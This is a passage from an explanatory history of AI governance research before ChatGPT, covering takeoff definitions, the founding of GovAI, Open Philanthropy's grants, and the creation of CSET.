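# The growth of AI governance research before ChatGPT, 2015 to 2021, and what drove it

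## What AI governance research, takeoff and the governance turn mean

AI governance research is the study of how societies should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence, and which laws, institutions and habits would help them do it. The field's best-known institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), took up its mission in 2016, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*, and separated from Oxford University in 2021. Its nearest counterpart in Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, was founded in 2019. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, funded both. The list of grants in its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* starts in 2015.

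The growth in AI governance research covered here came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, though ChatGPT usually gets the credit for the world's turn to AI governance. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls the release a "watershed moment" and adds that many analysts trace the surge in AI regulation to it. *Redefining AI governance* (2023), published by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute a year after the launch, describes a new era for policymakers. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that policymakers had woken up "quite abruptly" to what AI might do, but also that GovAI had been preparing for such a moment for years, so the release can't be why GovAI exists. Most of the disagreement over what motivated the people who built and funded GovAI involves words with more than one meaning.

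### AI governance and transformative AI

Open Philanthropy defines AI governance broadly, as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions, "not just governments", that will affect what AI does to society. Allan Dafoe, who led GovAI at the time, defined the subject in *AI Governance* (2020) by its goal, which is to learn how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI. By advanced AI he meant systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2020.

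Open Philanthropy took a similar approach in practice. Its staff funded governance work that they thought might improve the outcome of very powerful future AI, and they did not require grantees to care about such AI. A grant from that list is therefore good evidence of the funder's beliefs but not of the grantee's.

Business writers use "AI governance" to mean something else. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), a review of the academic literature, defines it as a system of rules, practices and tools that keeps an organisation's use of AI in line with its strategy, the law and ethical principles. A bank that checks its credit-scoring software for bias is doing AI governance in this sense. The literature on this kind of governance overlaps only partly with the work of GovAI and CSET, so counting papers with "AI governance" in the title would not measure the growth of the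 field this report covers.

The very powerful future AI has a name too. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" on Open Philanthropy's behalf. Roughly, it is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a great deal to judgment, Holden Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which any one of these would do:

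- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do, at about the cost of human labour, the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI that itself drives such a transition.

He meant the term to be less demanding than "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A system could be transformative while lacking many human abilities. Open Philanthropy later gave an extreme example: in theory, a few narrow systems could qualify if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and control, and that automation was the main cause of an unintended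 large-scale nuclear war.

Neither of Karnofsky's definitions depends on speed, so AI that remade the economy would qualify whether it took one year or forty.

### How to time a takeoff

"Takeoff" is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and the term is used to discuss how fast that passage happens. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, put the start at the first near-human AI and the end at AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They also allowed a different end point, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work.

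Two measures of takeoff speed have become standard. Bostrom's comes from his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and uses the clock. As AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) sets out his scale, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The clock starts at human-level machine intelligence and stops at superintelligence. Behind the scale is a small equation, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* reproduce:

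rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI does the improving itself, its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant, then intelligence grows exponentially, with d*I*/d*t* = *kI*. A large enough *k*, or falling recalcitrance, shortens the whole transition to days. This feedback does not arise if people keep supplying most of the effort.

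The cut-offs are subjective. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a takeoff of months as fast and one of years as slow, while Bostrom would count both a six-month and a three-year takeoff as moderate.

The other measure comes from *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The essay proposes using world output to distinguish a breakthrough inside a small group from a continuous acceleration across the economy. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast.

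An economy that doubles in four years grows at a yearly rate *g* where (1 + *g*)⁴ = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.19, or about 19% a year. One that doubles in a year grows by 100%. For Christiano's companion condition, an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, the rates are about 9% and 41% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the world economy's recent growth rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

If world output starts at 100 and grows 19% a year, it reaches 200 after four years. If it then doubles to 400 in the fifth year, the takeoff is slow. If output instead grows 3% a year, it reaches only about 113 after four years, and a doubling in the fifth year makes the takeoff fast. This measure has a sharp cutoff, although the difference between slow and fast is a matter of degree. For example, if growth is 5%, 10%, 20% and then 40%, output reaches 194 after four years, just short of doubling. A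 doubling in the fifth year would still count as a fast takeoff, even though the acceleration would have been obvious during those four years.

"Slow" is also a misleading word, and "gradual" is better. Growth of 19% is about six times the normal rate, and a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense means that AI has *more* effect on the world at an early stage, since weaker systems have already changed the economy before the strongest ones arrive. A gradual takeoff by this measure would not break with precedent. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run future of AI, checked estimates of world output back to prehistory for any doubling in *n* years that did not follow an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or fewer. The industrial revolution did not meet this test. The group found one clear instance, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and one probable instance between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around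 the beginning of agriculture, where the records are thin.

The same takeoff can be fast by one measure and slow by the other. If weaker AI doubled world output in four years, and human-level AI then arrived and became superintelligent within a week, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure but slow by Christiano's, because the four-year doubling came first. Christiano's measure dates only from 2018, midway through the years in which the field grew. In 2015 or 2016, "slow takeoff" probably meant a long transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, perhaps one lasting decades.

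Some forecasters object to any economic measure of takeoff, arguing that people could lose control of AI before growth figures show anything unusual. A later Open Philanthropy report measured takeoff by capabilities instead, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Because that measure came after 2021, it is of little help in understanding what people believed during the period covered here.

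### Three beliefs under one name

"Takeoff belief" is ambiguous. It can mean the belief that a takeoff may come within decades, which is a belief about timing that writers on AI usually call a timeline. Karnofsky held this belief in 2016. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more and called that view moderately robust, but he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, distinguishes timelines from takeoff speed.

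The phrase can also mean the belief that a takeoff will be so fast that governments and publics could hardly react while it happens, or the opposite belief, that it will be gradual, spread over years and with large visible effects before the most powerful systems exist. These beliefs contradict each other if they are about the same takeoff on the same measure, but either is consistent with Karnofsky's 10%.

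Researchers can also work on governance without settling how fast takeoff will be. Dafoe tied what he called the superintelligence perspective to fast takeoff, and presented it alongside two broader views of AI, as an ecology of many systems and as a general-purpose technology like electricity. He was so uncertain which would matter most that he wanted researchers to prepare for all three. Preferring a takeoff speed is different from predicting it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff more desirable than a fast one, but still thought it sensible for technical safety researchers to work mostly on the fast kind.

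A list of grants and founding years can settle whether AI governance research grew before ChatGPT, but it can't establish that a belief in gradual takeoff caused the growth. People often confuse the two claims, but to establish the second, one would have to show that the people who made the decisions held that belief at the time and would have decided otherwise without it.

### A turn in research and a turn in politics

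The "governance turn" is the shift of people, money and attention in AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI from doing great harm) from technical work alone towards policy, governments and the public. The phrase can refer to the growth of research, with new institutes, grants, fellowships and careers, or to a move into regulation and public advocacy, with bills, summits, open letters and changes in official opinion. Open Philanthropy made nearly the same distinction between governance research and governance "practice and influence".

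The case for ChatGPT as the cause is much stronger in politics than in research. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in the United States in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, though the researchers say they cannot rule out other influences in the same months. Nobody ran a comparable survey around the founding of GovAI, and one would probably have found little change.

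Research and politics overlap, however. Open Philanthropy supported CSET partly for the training and advice it could give to governments, which is closer to practice than to scholarship. The Schwartz Reisman Institute also points out that the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian AI bill were already under way when ChatGPT appeared.

### When language models became visible

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had been trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. Fearing malicious uses, OpenAI held back the full model and released a smaller one, 8% of its size according to MIT Technology Review. In May it moved to a "staged release" of successively larger versions. GPT-3 followed in 2020, and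 at first people outside OpenAI had to apply for access. Both models were news among researchers, programmers and people already working on AI policy, but most other people had never heard of them.

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free research preview, and co-founder Sam Altman called it an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* (2022). The World Economic Forum's *The AI Governance Summit* (2023) reports that it had a million users within five days. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, puts it at 100 million active monthly users by early 2023. The underlying technology was not new, as The Decoder's headline suggests, but anyone with an OpenAI account could now talk to it.

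Any claim about "visible AI progress" therefore has to specify when the progress was visible and to whom. Progress that a grant-maker could see in 2019 was not visible to a county commissioner until 2023. GovAI traces its mission to 2016, so if visible progress explains its beginnings, that progress must have been something other than GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

There are four competing explanations for the growth. The first is that beliefs about takeoff, in one of the three senses, persuaded founders and funders that governance work had to start early. The second is that specialists could already see AI progress, which was enough to drive the growth without any theory of takeoff. The third is that rivalry between the United States and China made AI a matter of national security and gave governments a reason to want experts. The fourth is that the years before 2022 only led up to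 the real turn, which came with ChatGPT.

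## How the Centre for the Governance of AI was formed, 2015 to 2021

GovAI's earliest predecessor was the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, which Oxford and Cambridge set up with a July 2015 grant, about a year before GovAI says its own mission began. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, awarded the grant with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. The recipients were the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The joint centre had $1.5 million to spend, or £1 million according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015).

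### The 2015 grant and its argument

The grant grew out of an open letter. In January 2015 FLI called for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed, as did the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Musk said he agreed with them and pledged $10 million. FLI then picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The Oxford-Cambridge centre received the largest award, a little over a fifth of the total. Many of the other teams worked on technical problems, such as how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. A few worked on law and policy. Peter Asaro, for example, proposed to study who is liable when an autonomous system does harm.

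*AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the project summary that won the funding. The applicants promised policies for governments, industry leaders and others to enact, with an explicit focus on the long term, when AI systems "come to exceed human capabilities in most domains of interest". They saw danger both in bad actors, including irresponsible governments, and in the unprecedented power of the technology itself. They argued that policy had often followed the implementation of earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, creating catastrophic risks. For superintelligence, they wanted policy to come first, with safety strategies developed before broadly superhuman, general-purpose AI became feasible, because those strategies "may require decades to implement".

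The argument compares the time that policy needs with the time that remains. Suppose a strategy takes thirty years to put in place. If superhuman AI is fifty years off, the work can wait for up to twenty years, but if it is twenty-five years off, the work is already late. Anyone who can't rule out the shorter period has a reason to begin at once, so the argument requires only a weak assumption about timing. The summary gives no date for superhuman AI and takes no position on takeoff speed. The speed matters little here, since even a takeoff lasting several years would be much shorter than the decades the applicants wanted for preparation.

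The centre's early output was less ambitious than the proposal. By September 2016 it had produced three papers and held two workshops. Bostrom wrote about what openness in AI development would mean for strategy, and Toby Ord compared the making of the atomic bomb with the making of AI. The paper that drew the most press attention, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, was technical. The centre also hired for both technical and policy work. The Future of Humanity Institute announced the appointment of Jan Leike, a technical researcher, together with that of Miles Brundage, who worked on policy.

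The promised policies took longer to develop. In 2018 Jade Leung, a doctoral student and researcher in the group that grew out of the centre, told FLI that the team did not yet have policy recommendations robust and concrete enough for the near term. She said much of the work was still about how to frame the problem.

### From Yale to Oxford

The centre's unfinished projects in 2016 included a plan by Carrick Flynn and Allan Dafoe for a "Global Politics of AI Research Group". Dafoe was then a political scientist at Yale who studied the causes of war. The group was to study geopolitical strategy, the domestic and international politics of AI, forecasting, and "policy levers for great power peace". When GovAI relaunched after leaving Oxford, it wrote that Ben Garfinkel, who later became its director, was a founding member. Dafoe also taught a seminar on the global politics of AI. *A Theory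 of International AI Coordination* (2018), a prize-issue essay in a Yale student journal, thanks Dafoe for the seminar and Flynn, Leung, Matthijs Maas, Baobao Zhang and Remco Zwetsloot for their help. All five appear in GovAI's annual reports as staff, authors or affiliates.

In a talk in Boston, Dafoe (2017) explained why a scholar of war should care about AI. Most battle deaths in the past seventy years came from the Second World War, he said, so anyone who wants to reduce such deaths should study the rare, enormous wars more than the common, small ones. He then extended the argument to future people. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, the total is 10,000 trillion lives. Even a very small cut in the risk of extinction then has a large expected value, and Dafoe thought AI posed such a risk.

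He based his view of timing on a survey of AI researchers that he had helped run. He read the results as giving a 10% to 20% chance that machines would be better than people at every task within ten or twenty years. He thought that probability was about right, and more than enough to justify a lot of research. The median researcher put a 5% probability on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

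Dafoe also argued for studying politics in particular. He reported a conjecture that making a powerful AI system safe might be not very hard if its developers had enough time to test the finished system, and almost impossible otherwise. Whether they have that time depends on whether they are racing other companies or countries, which is a question for political scientists. His argument would apply to a fast or a gradual takeoff, although he hoped humanity would have at least a few years' notice before machines overtook it.

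When Dafoe gave this talk he was still at Yale, but he was also helping FHI build what his hosts called its "AI Politics and Policy Group". Oxford's Governance of AI Program dates from the same year. Open Philanthropy had supported Dafoe at Yale in 2017 and continued to support him at Oxford. Its partner foundation, Good Ventures, lists a gift of £323,646 to Oxford for his research.

### Why the sources give different founding years

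According to GovAI's own history, Dafoe founded it in 2018 as the successor to the Yale group of 2016 and the Oxford programme of 2017. In its annual report for 2024, though, GovAI counts its work from the Yale group, writing that it has been helping institutions make decisions about AI "since 2016".

GovAI already existed before 2018 but changed its name that year. In its 2018 report, it explained that it now called itself a "Center" partly to signal how much it had grown and planned to grow. Others were slower to adopt the name. An article that FLI added to Kumar's account in 2018 still used the name Governance of AI Program and listed Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors.

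The same article says that the programme evolved from the 2015 centre, which GovAI's history leaves out. Both accounts are understandable, since FLI had paid for the centre, while GovAI traces its origins through Dafoe, who was at Yale when the centre opened. But Flynn and Dafoe's plan for the Yale group appeared among the centre's projects, so the centre and the Yale group were never really separate. The funding is best dated from 2015, and the group that became GovAI from 2016.

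FLI announced the $1.5 million about eight months before AlphaGo's best-known win. In early 2016 the program, built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. An account that starts in 2018 could miss that the money came first and wrongly treat the match as the cause of GovAI. The Oxford Martin School linked FHI's growth to Bostrom's bestselling *Superintelligence*, which Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed.

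In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe said that AI governance had grown for the same reasons as technical AI safety, about two years behind it. He suggested that AI researchers were likely to see the problem right away, while social scientists and policymakers were further from it. He thought that *Superintelligence* had had a huge effect on awareness of the dangers and AlphaGo a tremendous effect on awareness of transformative AI, and he mentioned AlphaGo as part of how he came to the subject himself. So the book probably did more than AlphaGo to bring about the 2015 centre, while AlphaGo may have helped to bring in Dafoe, who turned the centre's policy work into an institute.

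### What GovAI published

Dafoe had listed much of GovAI's later work before GovAI had its name. *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of his slides from the period when he had posts at both universities, gives a sample of projects on public opinion, China's AI industry, relations between governments and AI companies, the history of nuclear power and cryptography, and the balance between attack and defence. It also includes what he called the deployment problem, which is what to do if somebody made a breakthrough to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) tomorrow.

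Dafoe's 2018 research agenda divided such questions into three parts. One, on the "technical landscape", covers where AI is heading and how hard it will be to make safe. Another, on politics, covers how companies, governments and the public will pursue their interests, and what risks will follow. The last, on governance, covers what institutions people should build if they manage to cooperate, and which values those institutions should embody. The agenda sets out questions for other researchers rather than recommendations for governments. It came out of a small circle, and Dafoe especially thanked Bostrom, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI) and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, among others. The agenda is therefore weak evidence of what scholars outside that circle thought important.

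Two other 2018 reports, neither of which depends on a theory of takeoff, reached a wider audience. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with Brundage as first author, surveyed how criminals, states and others might misuse AI, and proposed ways to forecast, prevent and limit the harm. By GovAI's count, more than fifty outlets covered it. In March, Jeffrey Ding published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which compared China's national AI strategy with its earlier plans for science and technology. Ding also built an index of a country's AI potential, based on drivers of AI development such as hardware, data and talented scientists, and used it to measure China's.

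Ding's report brought GovAI into contact with US policymakers. In 2019 he and Helen Toner of CSET testified to Congress about Chinese AI. By then, his newsletter of translations from Chinese writing on AI had more than 6,000 subscribers. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding warned in *Foreign Affairs* against zero-sum thinking about China, and Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer argued that export controls are a poor tool for technologies like AI unless governments use them carefully.

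Zhang and Dafoe published their survey of American attitudes to AI in 2019, having questioned 2,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov the year before. Few people had studied public opinion on AI, so they chose breadth over depth and asked about automation at work, international cooperation, which governance problems mattered most, and whom people trusted to develop and regulate AI. An overwhelming majority of respondents believed that AI should be carefully managed, but they agreed much less about how. In a separate essay for the Brookings Institution, Zhang found no public agreement on how to regulate police use of facial recognition, social media algorithms or lethal autonomous weapons.

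The survey shows that Americans favoured careful management of AI about four years before ChatGPT, but not that they had thought much about AI. People can tell a pollster that a powerful technology needs careful handling without ever having worried about it, and such answers put little pressure on politicians.

The Windfall Clause, a more speculative paper that Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues published in 2020, proposed that AI developers promise in advance to share a substantial part of their profits with the world if transformative AI ever gave them an extremely large part of the global economy. A company risks little by making this promise while the windfall looks remote, but would have strong reason to refuse once the money was coming in. A company that had already promised might then try to escape its commitment. O'Keefe took up a version of this problem in a companion report on legal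 tools, where he noted that a transition to advanced AI could be so turbulent that earlier agreements would become useless or even harmful.

Not all of GovAI's researchers accepted the classic case for worrying about AI. In a 2020 interview Garfinkel, who was running GovAI a year later, argued that this case often relied on toy thought experiments and vaguely defined abstractions, such as the "optimization power" in Bostrom's equation. He still thought work on AI safety and governance seemed very valuable. Some predictions about takeoff depend on the claim that economic history points to explosive growth, which he examined the same year.

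### A small staff with a wide network

| Year | Core team | Affiliates and collaborators | Publications | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 full-time researchers | a network, without a number | more than 10 research outputs | GovAI, report for 2018 |
| 2019 | 7 researchers | 16 | 1 major report, 9 academic publications, 4 op-eds, 1 doctoral thesis | GovAI, report for 2019 |
| 2020 | 9 researchers | 21 | 2 major reports, 15 academic publications, 5 op-eds or posts | GovAI, report for 2020 |
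| Relaunch after leaving Oxford | 10 people, including managers and the president | 18 | | GovAI, relaunch notice |

The last row is not comparable with the others because it includes an operations manager and Dafoe, who by then only advised GovAI and collaborated on research. In the 2018 interview, Dafoe gave a looser count of "almost a dozen" people, which must have included some besides the five full-time researchers.

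GovAI reported gaining two researchers a year. That rate did not change after the release of GPT-2 in 2019 or GPT-3 in 2020. This is evidence against language models having driven its growth, but it is weak because the numbers are so small.

The figures also do not measure how many people wanted to work on AI governance. When GovAI opened a fellowship for newcomers in 2019, more than 250 people applied and it took five. In 2020 it took seven, about 5% of applicants. GovAI was probably limited more by its capacity to hire and supervise than by money. FHI, its host, received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018, and GovAI had smaller sums from FLI and others. GovAI later said that leaving Oxford had given it more flexibility in hiring.

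GovAI's influence extended beyond its core team because its affiliates carried its ideas and contacts into other organisations. By 2020 Flynn, Toner and Zwetsloot were at CSET, and O'Keefe and Brundage were at OpenAI. Brundage also co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, whose release first made language models a policy issue for specialists.

### Why GovAI left Oxford

GovAI's separation from Oxford in 2021 began when DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior role. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both appointments, and that GovAI's status as an affiliated research centre depended on his university post. GovAI gave this account in its announcement that it would become an independent non-profit, but did not explain there why Oxford ruled out a dual post.

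The refusal determined when GovAI left, but its leaders had already considered setting up a non-profit, which would have much lower administrative overhead and could take on new activities. Most of GovAI's members were by then at other universities, companies and think tanks, so an Oxford centre no longer suited its network. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates its independence to June 2021, though the move took several months. In its review of the year, GovAI reported that it had raised $3.8 million and that the Centre for Effective Altruism was its fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that lends a new organisation its legal status. The donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had also helped to found FLI. Garfinkel became acting director and Dafoe president.

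Dafoe's new job at DeepMind created a potential conflict of interest, which readers of the announcement raised at once. One commenter pointed out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, owned DeepMind, and that regulation of AI companies could affect its share price. GovAI's research agenda included how governments might take control of AI companies, and an employee of one such company would help lead the institute. GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation and that anyone with a clear conflict would withdraw from the decision concerned. It added that its policy work had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation, though the past year or two had brought more research that could lead to concrete advice. At its relaunch, GovAI said that it did not accept money from private companies.

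Later rules gave Garfinkel the final say, which limited Dafoe's formal power. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* policy describes Dafoe as chair of its advisory board and head of long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind, and acknowledges that such dual roles need careful attention. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether his position influenced which questions GovAI chose to study.

DeepMind and GovAI had been close before the move. In 2020 Dafoe and his co-authors, six of them from DeepMind, wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, on how to build machines that help people and each other to cooperate. The paper led to a $15 million foundation for research on the subject.

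FHI, GovAI's former home, closed in 2024, about three years after GovAI became independent. Sandberg (2024) introduced the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, as an epitaph.

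## Where Open Philanthropy's governance money went, and how CSET was founded

By the end of 2020, Open Philanthropy had committed about $62 million to work it classed as almost entirely AI governance. Of that, $55 million was a single grant to set up CSET in Washington, made when GovAI was adding about two researchers a year.

In late 2020, Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated many of these grants for Open Philanthropy, published a list of 37 grants that the foundation had made at least partly for their hoped-for effect on AI governance. The list is in the same post as the foundation's definition of AI governance. Muehlhauser guessed that the share of the money supporting such work was above 90% for 22 of the grants, between 35% and 90% for four, and below 35% for eleven. He called these figures rough guesses and said they played no official part in budgeting.

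### One grant outweighs the other twenty-one

The table shows the number of grants by year of award and the total value of those above 90%. The amounts come from the foundation's page for each grant, or a copy of that page, and include later adjustments. They leave out one 2020 grant to the RAND Corporation for work by the researcher Andrew Lohn.

| Year of award | Grants on the list | Grants above 90% governance | Value of the grants above 90% | Value without CSET |
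|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 | $2.1 million | $2.1 million |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | $55.0 million | $0 |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Total | 37 | 22 | $62.0 million | $7.0 million |

CSET accounts for 89% of the money, so the growth curve depends heavily on whether it is included. With CSET, the annual total jumps in 2019 and falls by more than 90% in 2020. The rest of the funding grew from $0.3 million in 2016 to $3.4 million in 2020, with a dip in 2018 and nothing in 2019.

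The big increase in the number of grants, as opposed to dollars, came in 2020, but most of that year's grants were small. Their median was about $118,000, compared with about $400,000 for the six grants of 2017 and 2018. Four of the 2020 grants, totalling less than $250,000, paid organisations only to explore possible future projects.

Award dates also exaggerate the spike, because Georgetown was to spend the $55 million over five years. Spread evenly, that is $11 million a year, still about three times the value of all the other governance grants of 2020.

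Muehlhauser warned against reading much into single years, because spending in the area fluctuated greatly with available staff time and especially with which opportunities he and his colleagues happened to find. So neither an empty year, as 2019 was apart from the CSET grant, nor a huge grant is a sign that the foundation's interest in AI had changed.

The table also leaves out large grants that only partly supported governance. The biggest was $30 million for OpenAI in 2017. Muehlhauser estimated that 35% to 90% of it, or $10.5 million to $27 million, supported governance. Counting that money would move the first big rise in funding from 2019 to 2017. He put the governance share of FHI's £13.3 million grant in 2018 below 35%, or at most about £4.7 million, and people outside the foundation can't narrow either range much.

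### What the money bought before CSET

The earliest grant on the list was the foundation's contribution to FLI's 2015 grant round. According to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, the foundation added $1,186,000 after concluding that FLI had received more good proposals than it could pay for. FLI had invited proposals for policy and forecasting centres as well as research projects, but Muehlhauser put the governance share of this grant below 35%, or about $415,000 at most.

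The first grant above 90% went to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in June 2016. The three-year grant came to $277,435 with a later addition. Hanson proposed to assume that human-level AI would come gradually, from the steady accumulation of many separate pieces of software, with no single firm, group or state in control, and to work out the social consequences. He hoped to write a book on the subject.

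Of all the governance grants, the one for Hanson's research comes closest to funding a particular view about takeoff, though Open Philanthropy didn't hold that view. In *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*, the foundation wrote that it did not believe his scenario was necessarily the most likely one. Its main worry was that it might later decide it should have foreseen that the scenario was very unlikely. It funded the work because it wanted careful analysis of many scenarios, and because Hanson had a plan ready and would otherwise have turned to other research.

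Two months before the award, Karnofsky and his colleague Alexander Berger had questioned Hanson about his doubts. The notes, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), concern a "hard takeoff", in which a single AI improves enormously within days or weeks and gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Hanson thought this very unlikely, mainly because he expected intelligence to be complicated. If the brain consists of many modules, improving any one of them does little for the whole. If a task passes through two modules that take equal time, doubling the speed of one makes the whole task 33% faster. With a hundred such modules, it makes the task only 0.5% faster.

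Hanson also argued from economic history. Software advances gave Google a large advantage in its own industry, but a small one relative to the world economy. Farming and industry spread because other people could copy new methods or trade with those who had them. A single AI could get far ahead of everyone else only if it never needed to trade or cooperate, and he saw no good reason to assume that.

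The foundation itself was more open to a sudden jump. It saw some possibility that a few more advances, each about as important as the recent ones in deep learning, would be enough for AI that matched human intelligence in the ways that mattered. In 2016 it was therefore funding Hanson, a critic of fast takeoff, while taking seriously a premise he rejected. It seems to have been hedging across scenarios, so the Hanson grant is not evidence that a belief in gradual takeoff started the spending.

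The other three 2016 grants went to FLI, AI Impacts and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that received $199,000 for work on AI scenarios and social impacts.

The March 2017 grant to OpenAI differed in that the foundation expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI and relatively little from the money itself (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI had approached the foundation about funding for safety research, and the foundation proposed general support of $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for, among other things, intensive analysis of future policy problems.

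The foundation reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably be an extraordinarily important organisation, with far more influence than groups that worked only on risk. It also found it very hard to predict or plan for anything ten or more years away, so much of its other spending on AI aimed to build a general field and culture that could react to many possible situations. This second argument, for field-building, holds whether takeoff is fast, gradual or a long way off.

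The foundation also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The following year, Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, which argued that takeoff would be gradual. Karnofsky could easily have heard that argument before his foundation funded CSET, but takeoff speed isn't among the published reasons for either grant.

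In May 2017, according to its *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, Open Philanthropy gave the school $1,536,222 for a fellowship, research and meetings on governance and policy for advanced AI, under Edward Parson and Richard Re. Two months later it gave Yale $299,320 for Allan Dafoe's research, enough to hire two full-time assistants, pay for travel and conferences, and support Dafoe while he worked partly at FHI. UCLA received about five times as much as the group that became GovAI, which suggests that the foundation was trying several places and did not yet know where the field would develop.

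### From a think-tank manuscript to a think tank

The case for CSET drew on an idea that Open Philanthropy had supported since August 2017. That month it gave $260,000 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for work by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig had already drafted a manuscript on the dangers that advanced technology posed for the US government, in biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as AI. The grant, for which Helen Toner was the investigator, paid for him to revise and publish the manuscript, hold a workshop and give about four speeches. The result was *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the national security community on managing the risk of losing control of advanced technology. In September 2018 the foundation gave another $400,352 so that Danzig could keep presenting these ideas to officials, according to Good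 Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*.

According to the foundation's summary, Danzig argued that people in national security and foreign policy often focus too much on technological superiority. In his view, being ahead of a rival does not make a country secure, because it does not prevent accidents or deal with what he called emergent effects, which are properties of a whole system that cannot be found in any one of its parts. His example was the First World War, which he saw as an emergent consequence of countries adapting to new technology.

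Four months after the second Danzig grant, the foundation made its largest AI grant up to that time. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates the $55 million grant to January 2019. The five-year grant was to launch a think tank that would give governments, the media and others nonpartisan technical analysis of new technologies and their effects on security, starting with AI.

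The foundation built its case largely around Jason Matheny, a former Assistant Director of National Intelligence who had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies. In 2018 he became a commissioner of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had just created. Earlier, he had worked for years in global health and co-founded the non-profit New Harvest. The foundation thought that he paid unusual attention to the risks of new technology and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with a given amount of money. It knew of nobody else who combined these qualities with his standing in government to the same degree. It had checked that standing in several conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policy, but these were on background, so readers can't verify them.

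Most of the founding team also came from government or had worked closely with it:

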